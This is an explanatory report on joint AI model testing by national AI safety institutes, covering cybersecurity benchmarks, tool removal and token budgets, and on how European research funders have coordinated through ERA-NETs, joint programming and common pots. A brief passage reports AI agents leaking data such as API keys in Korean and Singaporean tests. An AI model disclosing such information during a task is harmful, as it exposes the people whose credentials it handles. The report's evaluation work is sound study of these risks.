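### What the cybersecurity strand learned about settings

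The British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking puzzles. They agreed on a common set-up, then changed one setting at a time. In the baseline for the prompt comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark affected the score more than any setting the institutes varied.

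Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F barely changed. Two other settings limited how unusual Model F's output could be, and Model E ran without those limits, so giving both models the same temperature did not make their test conditions equal. The closing list of lessons in the full report swaps the two models, and the British summary repeats the mistake.

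**Prompts.** Two alternative prompts with more guidance on how to reason lowered average Intercode scores by about 1 to 6 points, though the main statistical analysis found no significant effect. In the pilot, by contrast, the institute that put the most work into its prompts got the highest reading score.

Each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the budget produced almost no extra successes because the model had mostly been repeating itself. Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might make good use of the extra tokens, so a limit that was high enough in 2025 could lead testers to underestimate a newer model's abilities.

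The institutes removed the agents' tool for running Python programs and, in a separate test, their tool for typing system commands. The agents usually found a workaround, such as running Python through the command line. Success rates fell only a little, but token use rose sharply. Without the Python tool, it rose 13-fold for Model E on Intercode and 120-fold for Model F. Two institutes that give agents different tools could therefore get similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens.

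Ten attempts per puzzle gave hardly more certainty than five. This is probably the most useful finding for an institute with a small budget, at least for tests like these.

Flaws in the test caused some of the failures. In one Intercode puzzle, the agents had to download a file that opened normally in a web browser but couldn't be reached from inside the test environment. Both models failed all ten attempts. Another puzzle told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, so evaluators can't simply add the failures back to the scores.

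In the pilot, the institutes noticed a fault because their scores disagreed. But a wrong file name in a shared puzzle would lower every institute's score in the same way, so they could all agree on a score that was too low. Agreement between institutes that use the same material is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The institutes found the faults in July by reading the logs of what the agents had done.

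### Which tests did the United States join?

The United States co-led the first exercise, the pilot, and joined part of the second, but did not join the third. In the second, it contributed input and analysis to the cybersecurity strand in February 2025, according to the Network's summary from that month. The report by Vij and colleagues does not list it among the participants in the multilingual strand, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also omits it. Someone who read only those two accounts would conclude that the United States had missed the whole second exercise.

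Later accounts of the July exercise are also confusing. Japan AISI says that ten countries took part, and the Singaporean institute has referred to testing with nine other members, which also makes ten. They may have been counting the whole Network. The July report lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them. Adan and colleagues, who reviewed every member's role in every exercise, also found that the United States was absent. The British strand used a version of Cybench created by CAISI, the American institute, but there is no documented American participation in the exercise.

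As far as the test reports show, the American withdrawal described in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* consisted of missing the third test. The reports don't mention any promise that the Americans broke or give a reason for their absence.

### A fourth test?

The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint test. Adan and colleagues looked for one and had found none by November 2026, and the AI Security Institute's July 2026 update on the Network did not mention one.

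The closest example is a test that involved only South Korea and Singapore. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how each institute ran three models through the same eleven office and customer-service scenarios ten times, for a total of 660 runs. The two institutes agreed on the tasks and the main settings, but each used its own software.

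Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores differed widely. The best model completed the task correctly and without leaking anything in 39.4% of Singapore's runs and only 8.2% of Korea's. The institutes attributed the difference to their set-ups, including the software that connected the model to its tools.

The scoring method made the gap look larger, because a run counted as fully successful only if the agent met all of the task's 5 to 15 conditions. The best model met 85% of the individual correctness conditions in Singapore and 73% in Korea. If a task had ten independent conditions, an agent that met each one 85% of the time would meet all ten in about 20% of runs (0.85 to the tenth power), while one that met each 73% of the time would do so in about 4%. A moderate difference in set-up can therefore produce a roughly fivefold difference in the share of fully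 successful runs.

The institutes could still agree on which model was best. But if a government had flagged any agent that succeeded in fewer than a quarter of runs, the best model would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

The Korean and Singaporean institutes made some progress on grading. They replaced broad questions about safety with narrow ones, such as whether an email disclosed an API key, a kind of password for software. In the runs they checked by hand, the automated grader disagreed with people on 6% to 7% of judgements about correctness and 18% of those about safety. These figures are only roughly comparable with the July averages of 23% and 28%, which came from different tasks.

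### Did joint testing save work or inform a decision?

The members have said that joint testing saved them time, but there is little evidence for this. In February 2025 they reported that agreeing on the set-up in advance had sped up their review, but they did not say by how much, and they were comparing one joint exercise with another. To show that cooperation saved work, they would have to compare the effort it took with what each institute would have spent alone, and the published accounts include no such figures.

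Joint testing also created work. The pilot needed weekly meetings, and the later exercises needed thousands of translations and a lot of grading by hand. This may have been a good use of time, since the members got language expertise that few of them had in-house, but it gave them better tests rather than the same tests with less effort.

There is also no documented case of an institute cancelling one of its own tests, or a government making a decision about a model, because of a joint result. The Network said in February 2025 that its results should not be taken to show whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. In July it also withheld the models' names, so a regulator reading the findings could not tell which company had made the agent with the 23% pass rate.

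## How did Europe try to align national research programmes, and did it work?

European research funders have held more than 900 joint calls for proposals since 2004, but the official evaluations found few countries that had changed the rest of their research spending to match what they had agreed with others. The AI institutes' joint testing, which is on a much smaller scale, has not visibly changed their own plans either.

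European governments used two main instruments. In 2002 the EU introduced ERA-NETs, which were networks of national funding bodies. (ERA stands for European Research Area, the EU's plan to let researchers and knowledge move freely between its members.) Joint Programming Initiatives, launched after 2008, were ten groups of countries that each agreed a research agenda on one social problem, such as neurodegenerative disease or the state of the oceans. Governments were then meant to adapt their national programmes to the agenda.

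### Why a joint call is not programme alignment

Suppose a country spends €50 million a year on dementia research and puts €2 million of it into a joint call. The call may fund excellent projects, but the country spends the other €48 million as it would have anyway. If the ministry instead reads the common agenda, sees that two neighbours are already working on early diagnosis, and moves its own money into research on care, it has aligned its programme even if it never joins a call.

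*Evaluation of Joint Programming to Address Grand Societal Challenges* (Hunter, Hernani and colleagues, 2016) quotes a working group of national officials, who defined countries as aligning when they "modify their national programmes, priorities or activities" as a consequence of adopting joint priorities. By this definition, a country whose programme already fit the joint agenda has not aligned. Alignment is therefore much harder to prove than joint calls are to count, because an evaluator has to know what the ministry would have funded otherwise.

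Alignment also involves far more money than joint calls. *Review of the Joint Programming Process* (Acheson, Annerberg and colleagues, 2012) put the nationally managed share of the EU's public research money at 88%. Even a small change in how countries spent that money could matter more than many joint calls.

### ERA-NETs: getting funders to work together

The European Commission let funders choose their own subjects and supported 71 networks in the scheme's first phase, from 2002 to 2006. By 2008 the scheme had drawn more than 900 participants from over 40 countries. Most were ministries that owned research programmes or the agencies and research councils that ran them.

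The Commission contributed about €2.6 million per network on average, mainly for coordination, travel and administration. The funders had to pay for the research themselves.

Each network was to work through four steps:

1. The funders exchanged information about their programmes and how they ran them.
2. They looked for common problems, including gaps in research and rules that made cooperation difficult.
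3. They planned joint activities and agreed on procedures, such as how to judge proposals.
4. They carried out joint research activities, usually by holding a joint call.

The European Commission's *FP6 ERA-NET Study* (2009) found that 54 of the 71 networks reached the last step, developing and funding at least one joint call. It counted 115 calls worth about €774 million, although 18 of these were still only plans in December 2008. Pilot calls and longer joint programmes brought the total to about €1.1 billion, compared with the €182 million that the Commission had spent on the networks.

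This was an achievement, since the EU had never before paid national funding bodies to work together in this way. The funding bodies learned how other countries chose projects, and some started using international panels to judge proposals that only domestic reviewers had judged before.

### What did the ERA-NETs change at home?

The consultants surveyed the networks' coordinators and participants and held 156 interviews. About nine in ten coordinators replied, as did 432 of about 900 participants. The consultants concluded that the networks' direct effect on national programmes was "relatively small". Only 16% of respondents rated an ERA-NET's influence on national research policy as fairly high.

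Most participants estimated that somewhat less than a quarter of the participating programmes' budgets had gone into joint calls or programmes, and the consultants suspected the true share was much lower. The main change was that researchers had new opportunities to work across borders. There was also some, though less, evidence that countries had reduced duplication or added new subjects to existing programmes.

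Some survey answers were more favourable. Around half of the participants said that national budgets for their subject had risen because of the ERA-NET, and a large majority saw some influence on national policy beyond that subject. These answers are compatible with the 16% figure if most of the influence was slight. The respondents had helped run the networks, and nearly all of them thought taking part had been worthwhile, so they were more likely to overstate the effect than understate it. The consultants also could not separate the effect of the ERA-NETs from that of other European initiatives at the time.

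Funders mostly used the networks for extra activities alongside their national policies. A majority of participants said that differing national priorities were an obstacle, and a majority also had problems with their own countries' administrative and legal rules. The networks had a larger effect in countries whose policymakers considered the work important.

Participants who contributed more to joint calls also reported more change in their national programmes. The experience may have persuaded ministries that cooperation was useful. But countries already keen on cooperation would probably have done more of both, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

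The ERA-NETs did well by the standard of the consultants, who had not expected a voluntary scheme with a small budget to reshape national research within a few years. The scheme was good at producing joint calls for proposals. The next instrument was supposed to deal with the national programmes themselves.

### Joint Programming Initiatives: a more ambitious plan

In 2008 the Commission considered four options. It could continue with the existing networks, make more use of joint programmes based on EU law, lead a new process itself, or let national governments lead. It chose the last option, with itself as facilitator. The governments endorsed the plan that December on condition that participation was voluntary.

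A high-level group of national officials then selected the subjects. An initiative on neurodegenerative disease began as a pilot in 2009. Nine others followed, covering agriculture and climate change, diet and health, cultural heritage, ageing, antimicrobial resistance, climate knowledge, cities, water, and oceans.

The members of each initiative would agree on a strategic research agenda, which set out what research the problem required, and then on a plan for carrying it out. Each government could use the agenda to decide what to fund at home, what to do with other countries, and what to leave to EU programmes. Its ministries and agencies would then change their own calls for proposals, or the money they gave directly to research institutes, to match.

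In 2012, Acheson and colleagues reviewed the progress of all ten initiatives. They sent questionnaires to the initiatives' coordinators and to national decision-makers, studied documents, and held follow-up discussions. They thought the initiatives had made a good start and called their progress "very satisfactory". However, the review group was not entirely independent, because its six members included the chair of the high-level group that oversaw the whole process and the chair of the climate initiative.

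The review's details were less encouraging than its overall verdict. The group divided the development of an initiative into six stages, starting with an agreed vision or agenda. Only the two oldest initiatives, on neurodegenerative disease and on agriculture, had launched and funded joint calls. None had reached the last stage, in which countries would run multi-year programmes together and cooperate from planning to evaluation. This was hardly surprising, since six of the ten had started within the previous year. But Acheson and colleagues already worried that governments lacked the commitment to reach that stage, and warned them against treating joint programming as a source of new money for individual calls.

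### The 2016 evaluation

The next group of experts had more to judge. Hunter and colleagues interviewed the chairs of all ten initiatives, surveyed national policy officials in 33 countries, and compared the initiatives with four other European networks. They concluded that joint programming did not have enough commitment from national governments to achieve its potential. The survey found that:

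- fewer than half of the 33 countries considered themselves highly active in the initiatives
- only three described their commitment to joint programming as very high
- no EU member expected to increase its participation significantly
- about 30% were dissatisfied with the initiatives
- all the newer EU members, and just over half of the older 15, said limited financial capacity was a high or very high barrier.

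The initiatives had held 32 joint calls by the end of 2015. The evaluation's summary puts the money committed to them at almost €265 million, but its main text puts it at more than €355 million. The experts found that countries were investing no more through the initiatives than through the best ERA-NETs, even though the initiatives were supposed to have much stronger political backing.

Eight of the ten chairs believed that their agendas had influenced national programmes, but none of the national officials the experts interviewed claimed that their country was doing much to align its research with the initiatives' work. Both accounts could be partly right, since a ministry can borrow ideas from an agenda without moving much money. The officials' account is probably the better guide to spending, because they were describing their own budgets and had little reason to play down their cooperation.

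The initiatives should not be judged too harshly. Several had finished their agendas only in 2013 or later, and national programmes take time to change. Many governments were also cutting budgets after the financial crisis. Even so, the officials did not expect much more commitment in the following years, so time alone seemed unlikely to solve the problem.

### Where did the process break down?

The initiatives were most successful at agreeing on an agenda. All ten did so, and their members learned from each other and built trust in the process. Agreement could be slow, though. The initiative on cities started in 2011 and adopted its first agenda in late 2015, partly because the subject involved so many different groups.

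Four initiatives reported being unable to make decisions at board meetings because some delegates had no authority to commit their countries. A delegate from a research ministry might also need the agreement of the health or environment ministry, and then have to persuade the same people again to carry out the decision. France dealt with this by setting up "mirror groups", which brought the relevant national bodies together to prepare a common position. Norway set up a committee for each initiative and invited every interested ministry, including those that weren't paying.

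Some countries funded the best proposals on any subject, so they had no national water programme, for example, that a ministry could adapt to the water agenda. To join a call, they took a small temporary budget out of general research funds. Sweden set aside money specifically for joint European projects, which made it easier for Swedish funders to take part but did not by itself change how they spent the rest of their money.

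Paying for administration was difficult. The initiatives needed staff to organise meetings and carry out the agenda, but many members couldn't or wouldn't contribute cash. The Commission covered part of the cost with a series of temporary grants, so staff had to spend time applying for the next one. Two Spanish officials told the experts that money for running an initiative was "more needed than the research funding money". Some countries lent staff instead. The AI institutes could do this too, but the work would then depend on which of them could spare people.

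Few politicians were paying attention either. An Austrian official said the initiatives weren't visible enough for anyone to move money to them from national programmes. A minister who did so would be taking it from researchers at home, who would notice the loss.

Italy went further than most in its health research. It stopped funding a topic through its national schemes if researchers could get money for it through one of the initiatives. A topic could therefore lose its Italian funding altogether if the joint call was cancelled or no Italian team won.

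The high-level group had separately studied what made alignment possible. It stressed strong national commitment, a national strategy that included all the relevant bodies, and using the national budget to bring about change. In January 2016 its vice-chair announced plans for a mutual learning exercise in which countries would compare their research systems. The 2017 exercise examined these national conditions. By then, the main obstacle was clearly inside the member countries, and better European agendas would not have removed it.

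### How did the initiative on neurodegenerative disease do?

The initiative on neurodegenerative disease, known as JPND, had the best chance of success. Most countries already treated conditions such as Alzheimer's disease as a priority, and JPND had started before the others. France provided its chair and secretariat. Each member had one vote, so the largest funders couldn't outvote everyone else.

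The initiative on antimicrobial resistance started two years later with a narrower subject. Its organisers had to go country by country to find out what research was under way.

| | Neurodegenerative disease | Antimicrobial resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2009 | 2011 |
| Full members at the end of 2015 | 29 | 19 |
| Research agenda adopted | 2011 | End of 2013 |
| Joint calls by the end of 2015 | 7 | 2 |
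| Share of all ten initiatives' call money | 29% | 6% |

JPND's share is about €103 million if the evaluation's higher total is correct, and about €77 million if the lower one is. Even the higher figure is only about €0.7 million per member per year between 2011 and 2015. The money paid for useful projects, but it was far too little to change the direction of dementia research in a large country.

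JPND therefore needed its members to change how they spent the rest of their dementia budgets. By 2014 it was one of only three initiatives that had estimated total research spending on their subject. Countries that already funded dementia research probably accepted a shared agenda more easily, but many of them would have funded similar research without it, which makes its effect harder to see.

JPND still depended on help from the Commission, which gave it two grants for coordination and added money to a joint call. Its chair said that getting decisions on funding and strategy had required a lot of attention to officials and procedures in each country. Similarly, the chair of the antimicrobial initiative complained that some members couldn't or wouldn't pay a fee to keep it running.

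### Why did measurement research do better?

One of the networks that Hunter and colleagues used for comparison, in metrology (the science of measurement), was much more successful at alignment. By 2016 it coordinated more than half of the participating countries' combined national budgets for metrology, and its common agenda dominated all the national programmes.

The countries built the metrology network over roughly a decade, with EU support at every stage. It began as an ordinary ERA-NET, then held a larger joint call with EU money, and later became a joint programme under an EU treaty article that lets the EU take part in programmes run by several member states. By 2016 it was in its fourth phase, with 27 member countries and its own legal entity.

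The metrology network's subject was also narrow, and most countries have a national measurement institute that does much of the research itself. The head of such an institute can redirect its laboratories without reorganising a system of university grants. AI safety institutes are more like these bodies than like research ministries, so they may find it easier to align their programmes than most of the Joint Programming Initiatives did. But the metrology network had stable EU funding and a legal basis that the AI safety institutes lack, and measurement standards rarely cause the kind of political argument that led to Britain's loss of access in autumn 2026.

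### Variable geometry: joining only what you want

When the governments endorsed joint programming in 2008, they adopted variable geometry, the rule that countries can choose which joint actions to take part in. A country could belong to the water initiative and ignore the one on cultural heritage, or join a single call without becoming a member.

Variable geometry made the initiatives much easier to start, because nobody had to wait for every government to agree. It also brought in countries from outside Europe. By the end of 2015, the agriculture initiative had 21 full members and another 13 countries that took part only in its joint calls. Acheson and colleagues thought variable geometry had contributed to the initiatives' success, but added that it required trust, which took time to build.

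The drawback was that the effort depended heavily on a few countries. Seven of them (Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands, France, the UK, Italy and Norway) supplied nearly two-thirds of the money for joint calls. Hunter and colleagues classed 12 countries as leaders, 7 as selective players and 16 as marginal ones. Most of the leaders expected only to maintain their participation, while most of the marginal players expected to do more, even though they had the least to spend. A Bulgarian official said that the country lacked both the experts and the political capacity to take a more active part.

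Letting countries choose what to fund also makes it harder to carry out a whole agenda. Members can all approve a list of ten research priorities and then fund the same three, because no country has to fund the other seven. Shared costs such as a secretariat are especially at risk of going unfunded, since a country can join the calls it likes without paying for the staff who run them.

The AI institutes already work this way, so the July 2025 joint test could go ahead without the United States. But this flexibility also means no member can be sure another will take part in the next test.

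### What did more than 900 joint calls achieve?

Joint calls kept growing while programme alignment struggled. ERA-LEARN (2025), a project that collects statistics on European research partnerships, counted 901 joint calls between 2004 and the end of 2024, including a few that were still open. The calls funded about 11,000 projects, although ERA-LEARN estimated some numbers where partnerships hadn't supplied data.

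National funders had budgeted more than €10.2 billion for these calls, not counting those under Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that began in 2021. They budgeted this before the proposals were judged, so actual spending may differ.

Funders also kept holding joint calls after the EU stopped adding money. Under ERA-NET Cofund, a later version of the ERA-NET scheme, the EU contributed to one joint call and the funders could then organise more by themselves. Of the 198 calls that had closed by the end of 2024, 121 had no EU contribution. Public bodies evidently found the calls useful enough to fund without a subsidy, but EU money had helped set up their networks, so they might not have started without it.

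The sums are still small beside national research spending. Spread over 21 years, €10.2 billion comes to about €0.5 billion a year. In 2005 alone, the EU and its then 25 members spent €80 billion on public research programmes. Annual pledges have since grown to a little over €2 billion, with almost €9 billion pledged under Horizon Europe so far. The Horizon Europe figure covers more types of partnership than the earlier one, but the annual amount is still only about 3% of what Europe spent in 2005.

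The 11,000 projects are good evidence that national funders can run competitions together, but they provide little evidence about whether the same funders changed the rest of their programmes. Germany's state secretary for research told the 2016 evaluators that call volume and participation were too narrow a measure of the initiatives' work, and that benefits such as greater use of shared research facilities should also be recorded.

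### Partnerships in 2026

The EU has since resumed a more central role. Under Horizon Europe, joint calls increasingly come from co-funded partnerships, in which the EU and national funders share the costs. For 2025, ERA-LEARN expected at least 14 calls from these partnerships and just one from a Joint Programming Initiative. Although governments wanted to lead in 2008, with the Commission helping, many were readier to cooperate when the Commission also contributed funding.

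After a year of discussions with people who run the newer partnerships, ERA-LEARN described a system that had become more established but also more complex and harder to coordinate. EU databases have no official data on the projects that co-funded partnerships support, according to ERA-LEARN's *European Commission publishes Annual Report on RTD Activities*. ERA-LEARN went through the partnerships' websites and found at least 1,700 projects from the 15 that had published figures.

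Partnerships are likely to change again when Horizon Europe ends. The European Commission proposes to start the next research programme on 1 January 2028 and plans a single law for Joint Undertakings, which are partnerships with their own legal identity. It hopes the law will give them all the same rules.

### Would a European Research Area Act force countries to align?

The EU and its member states already have a legal duty to coordinate their research so that national and EU policies are consistent, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)62* (2025) explains. But the treaty leaves the details open, and most governments had long opposed more specific legislation. According to ERA Portal Austria, the Commission pursued such legislation only after several crises and worries about Europe's competitiveness created new support for it.

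In early December 2026 the Commission proposed a European Research Area Act. Mugur (2026), in *Comisia Europeană propune Actul privind Spațiul European de Cercetare (ERA Act)*, calls it the first EU regulation designed specifically to deepen the single market for research. The Act would break with two decades of mostly voluntary cooperation, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state.

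The proposed ERA Act would create a common strategic agenda and require countries to have multi-year research and innovation plans, according to EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026). It refers to the EU's aim to invest 3% of GDP in research and development but sets no binding national spending targets. EU-LIFE, an alliance of life-science research centres, welcomed the proposal but wanted firmer provisions on investment and coordination.

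The European Parliament had asked for more. It voted 399 to 78, with 69 abstentions, for a resolution calling for better alignment between EU and national research, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *The upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* (2026). Parliament's *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* also asked for the Act to include the 3% target and national targets for total research spending.

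Compulsory national plans would make alignment easier to check, because evaluators could compare a country's plan with the common agenda and then see whether its spending changed. This was hard to do for the Joint Programming Initiatives. But a government could meet the requirement by writing down what it already intended to do. A compulsory plan may not achieve much more than a voluntary agenda did unless someone with influence over the budget wants to change the national programme.

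Parliament and the member governments still have to negotiate the ERA Act. In *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*, Maassen and Palmowski (2026) expect it to take a long time to become law, so alignment remains largely voluntary for now.

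## How do joint calls share out money, and what do the sharing rules cost?

Funders that hold a joint call have to decide whose money pays for which researchers. Most European funders pay only for researchers in their own country. This rule is easy to defend at home, but it leaves some of the best proposals without a grant. A study of Eurostars, a European grant programme for small companies, found that the rule made the programme less effective and that a shared reserve could have avoided much of the loss.

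### Real, virtual and mixed pots

In a real common pot, every government pays into one budget. A panel ranks the proposals, and a central office funds them in that order until the money runs out, regardless of which country the researchers work in.

A virtual common pot also has one panel and one ranking, but the money stays in national budgets and each country pays only its own researchers. Proposals usually come from teams in several countries, and if any of those countries has run out of money, the whole project goes unfunded, however good the proposal is.

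Mixed mode adds a smaller shared reserve to the national budgets. The funders can spend the reserve on researchers whose own countries have run out of money, or on the best proposals first, wherever they come from. Mixed mode is typical for joint calls that receive EU money, according to ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*.

Governments mostly prefer the virtual pot because they want juste retour (French for "fair return"), meaning that a country gets back in grants about what it paid in. A real pot can't guarantee this. *Joint programming in European science and technology policy* (Hünermund and Licht, 2016) adds that with a real pot, governments may be tempted to cut their own funding and rely on their partners', and some countries might have to change their laws to take part. It cites an estimate that 80% of Europe's joint programmes use virtual pots.

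Joint calls made up only 0.37% of government research budgets in 2011, according to *An assessment of the impact of the FP7 ERA-NET scheme* (Doussineau, Harrap and colleagues, 2014). Ministries evidently cared about getting back what they put in (juste retour) even when very little of their money was involved.

### A worked example

Suppose countries A, B, C and D can each pay for two grants, eight in total. Six teams apply, and each team member needs one grant. This is a variant of an example from Hünermund and Licht.

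| Rank | Team members' countries | Real pot | Virtual pot | Virtual pot plus a reserve of two grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, B | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | B, C, C | Funded | – | Funded |
| 3 | A, C | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 4 | B, D | – | – | – |
| 5 | C, D, D | – | Funded | – |
| 6 | A, D | – | – | – |

With a real pot, the top three proposals need 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 grants, which uses up the budget. Researchers in A get two grants, those in B and C get three each, and those in D get none. D's minister has paid for one researcher in B and one in C, and has to explain this at home.

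With a virtual pot, proposal 1 uses one of A's grants and both of B's. Proposal 2 then fails because B can't pay for its one researcher, even though C could pay for the other two. Proposal 3 uses A's second grant and C's first. Proposal 4 fails because B has no money left. Proposal 5 uses C's last grant and both of D's. By proposal 6, neither A nor D has any money.

Every country now gets back exactly what it paid, and no money is left over. But the fifth-best proposal gets a grant and the second-best doesn't, so the average rank of the winners has worsened from 2 to 3.

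Adding a reserve of two grants would cover B's researcher in proposal 2 and C's researcher in proposal 3, so the same three proposals would win as with the real pot. The remaining proposals all need money from A, B or C, which have none left, so D's two grants would stay unspent. D wouldn't have paid for anyone abroad, but its researchers would still get nothing. A real pot with the same ten grants would also have funded proposal 4, which includes a researcher in D.

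The reserve also has to be extra money in this case. If each country had given up half a grant to fund it, B and C would have run out sooner. The reserve would have been empty after proposal 2, and only the top two proposals would have gone ahead.

Besides juste retour, the virtual pot has one other advantage, that a country can't gain by underpaying. If B put nothing into the real pot, the other countries' six grants would still pay for proposals 1 and 2, and B's researchers would receive three of those grants, whereas in a virtual pot they would receive none.

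### How Eurostars made it possible to measure the cost

Eurostars supports small and medium-sized companies that do research with partners in other countries. Its first phase ran from 2008 to 2013, with 33 countries and a budget of €472 million. Hünermund and Licht put the EU's share at a quarter. Each project needed at least two such companies from two countries, and universities could join. At least two independent experts assessed each proposal, which was scored from 0 to 600 and needed at least 400 to be eligible. Each country paid only its own applicants, an arrangement called a virtual common pot.

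It is usually hard to tell whether research grants help companies grow, because funders pick the most promising proposals and the companies behind them might have grown faster anyway. The virtual pot accidentally made a fairer comparison possible. Two German companies might submit proposals that both score 450, one with a Dutch partner and the other with a partner in a country that has just run out of money. Only the company with the Dutch partner gets a grant, for a reason unrelated to the quality of either proposal.

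The economists Paul Hünermund and Dirk Czarnitzki compared companies in this position. They used the availability of national money as an instrument, meaning something that affects who gets a grant but shouldn't otherwise affect how a company grows. Because the gaps occurred across a wide range of scores, the comparison wasn't limited to proposals that had narrowly won or lost.

This method would fail if ambitious companies had deliberately chosen partners from countries with plenty of money. Hünermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens used the same method to study the programme's academic partners in *The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production*. They think it unlikely that companies chose partners this way, because applicants couldn't look up how each country's budget compared with demand, and a company can't easily swap one specialised partner for another.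 Countries with more money might also have had healthier economies, so an early version of the study accounted for national growth rates.

### What did the virtual pot cost?

Hünermund and Czarnitzki found no average effect of the grants on jobs or sales. But the effect rose with project quality, and grants for the best projects helped companies grow. Under a virtual pot, some lower-ranked projects are funded ahead of higher-ranked ones, so the same money produces less growth.

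According to Hünermund and Licht, each job that the grants created cost 27% more than it would have with a real pot. This probably understates the study's finding. The working paper *Estimating the local average treatment effect of R&D subsidies* (Hünermund and Czarnitzki, 2016) estimates that a real pot would have reduced the cost per job by 27%. A cut of that size, such as from €100 to €73, would mean that each job cost 37% more than it would have with a real pot.

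The estimate also changed between versions of the study. The right-hand column below shows each version's result converted to the same scale.

| Version | What it estimated | Extra cost per job in the virtual pot |
|---|---|---|
| Conference slides, 2015 | €54,679 per job, or €41,847 with a real pot | 31% |
| Working paper, 2016 | A real pot would have cut the cost per job by 27% | 37% |
| Journal article, 2019 | A real pot would have created 53% more jobs | 53%, if spending stayed the same |

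The slides are Czarnitzki and Hünermund's *Estimating the Local Average Treatment Effect of R&D Subsidies*, and the journal article is Hünermund and Czarnitzki's *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program* (2019). The article also estimates that sales would have been 48% higher with a real pot.

The real pot does better in all three versions, but the percentages are not very reliable as precise figures. The economists calculated the cost per job by dividing the grant money by the number of extra jobs, which was small and uncertain. In the slides, the average effect was between about 0.3 and 0.8 extra employees per company per year, depending on the statistical controls, and the margins of error easily included zero. About 35% of the employment data was also missing at that stage.

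The comparison also assumes that governments would have contributed the same amount to a real pot. A real pot could have created the same number of jobs with about 23% less money on the 2015 figures and about 35% less on the 2019 figures. If governments had responded to a real pot by cutting their contributions by more than these percentages, the virtual pot would have been the better choice. The study can't show how they would have responded.

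It also measures jobs and sales at small companies, which an AI safety institute would not be aiming to increase. Hünermund and colleagues found that Eurostars led academic scientists to publish about 25% more papers with industry co-authors but did not significantly increase their total output. They did not estimate what a real pot would have done for science. Hünermund and Licht argue that a virtual pot always loses something if better projects have larger effects. For AI safety research, the loss would also depend on whether reviewers can recognise the better projects in advance, which is hard in a young field.

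### How much would a shared reserve have helped?

Hünermund and Czarnitzki also simulated mixed mode. Hünermund and Licht say Eurostars would have avoided "a large fraction" of the extra cost if it had used the EU's 25% as a real common pot and left the rest in national budgets. In the slides' figures for an even split between the two, the cost per job falls to €42,746, which removes about 93% of the difference between the virtual pot and the real one.

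So governments might keep most of the political protection of the virtual pot while giving up little of the benefit of a real one. The EU had already supplied the money for a reserve, but Eurostars used it to top up the national budgets. The simulation has the same weaknesses as the rest of the study, but its main result is plausible, since a single missing grant can block a whole team and a small reserve can cover that grant.

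The next phase of Eurostars, from 2014 to 2020, kept the same selection process. Selected projects could get no money if others had used up a country's budget, which an interim evaluation had called a key weakness. The European Commission's *Final Evaluation of Eurostars-2* (2024) says this problem probably continued, though it did not examine it fully. In the six rounds with complete figures, countries' actual funding also differed considerably from their commitments, partly because a ranking based on quality won't match the amounts each country has set aside. Greece committed no money for grants, and there were only eight Greek applications in seven years.

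### How ERA-NET Cofund networks filled the gaps

Under ERA-NET Cofund, a gap in the ranking could cost the funders EU money. The EU paid up to 33% of what a call spent on projects, but the funders had to fund proposals in ranked order, and the EU counted only those above the first gap when calculating its contribution. In the worked example, a virtual pot would have had its first gap at proposal 2, so only proposal 1 would have counted.

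ERA-LEARN's *First experiences of ERA-NET Cofund Projects* (2015) includes answers from nine of the first eleven networks on how they share out EU money. Six put 30% to 50% of it into a "balancing pot" to fill gaps and divided the rest among the national funders. The other three planned to put all of it into a common pot, even though some funders might then get no EU money back.

If the EU paid its full 33%, a balancing pot of this kind came to between 10% and 17% of all the money in the call. That is less than the 25% in the Eurostars simulation, so the pot might not have filled every gap.

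Some networks also limited how many teams they invited to submit full proposals, or increased national budgets once they saw the demand. Funders could agree that one country's agency would pay for a researcher from another. They could also score proposals in broad bands, so that several tied and the funders could choose the ones they could afford. This formally follows the ranking, but which of the tied proposals win still depends on national budgets.

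The networks answered the survey before any of them had reported a final ranking to the Commission, so it covers their plans but not how well those plans worked.

### The Alignment Project

The closest thing to a joint call among AI safety institutes is the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and on keeping them under human control. Its funders include the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, but it isn't a Network project.

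| Type of funder | From July 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public and research bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Technology companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropic and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

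The fund started with £15 million and grew to £27 million when the second group joined, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and awarded grants to 60, an average of about £450,000 each if the fund spent all its money. The announcement specifies the size of only one contribution, OpenAI's £5.6 million.

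The Alignment Project may not open another round soon. In February 2026, the British government wrote in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that it expected one to open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's web page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, has since listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, but the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

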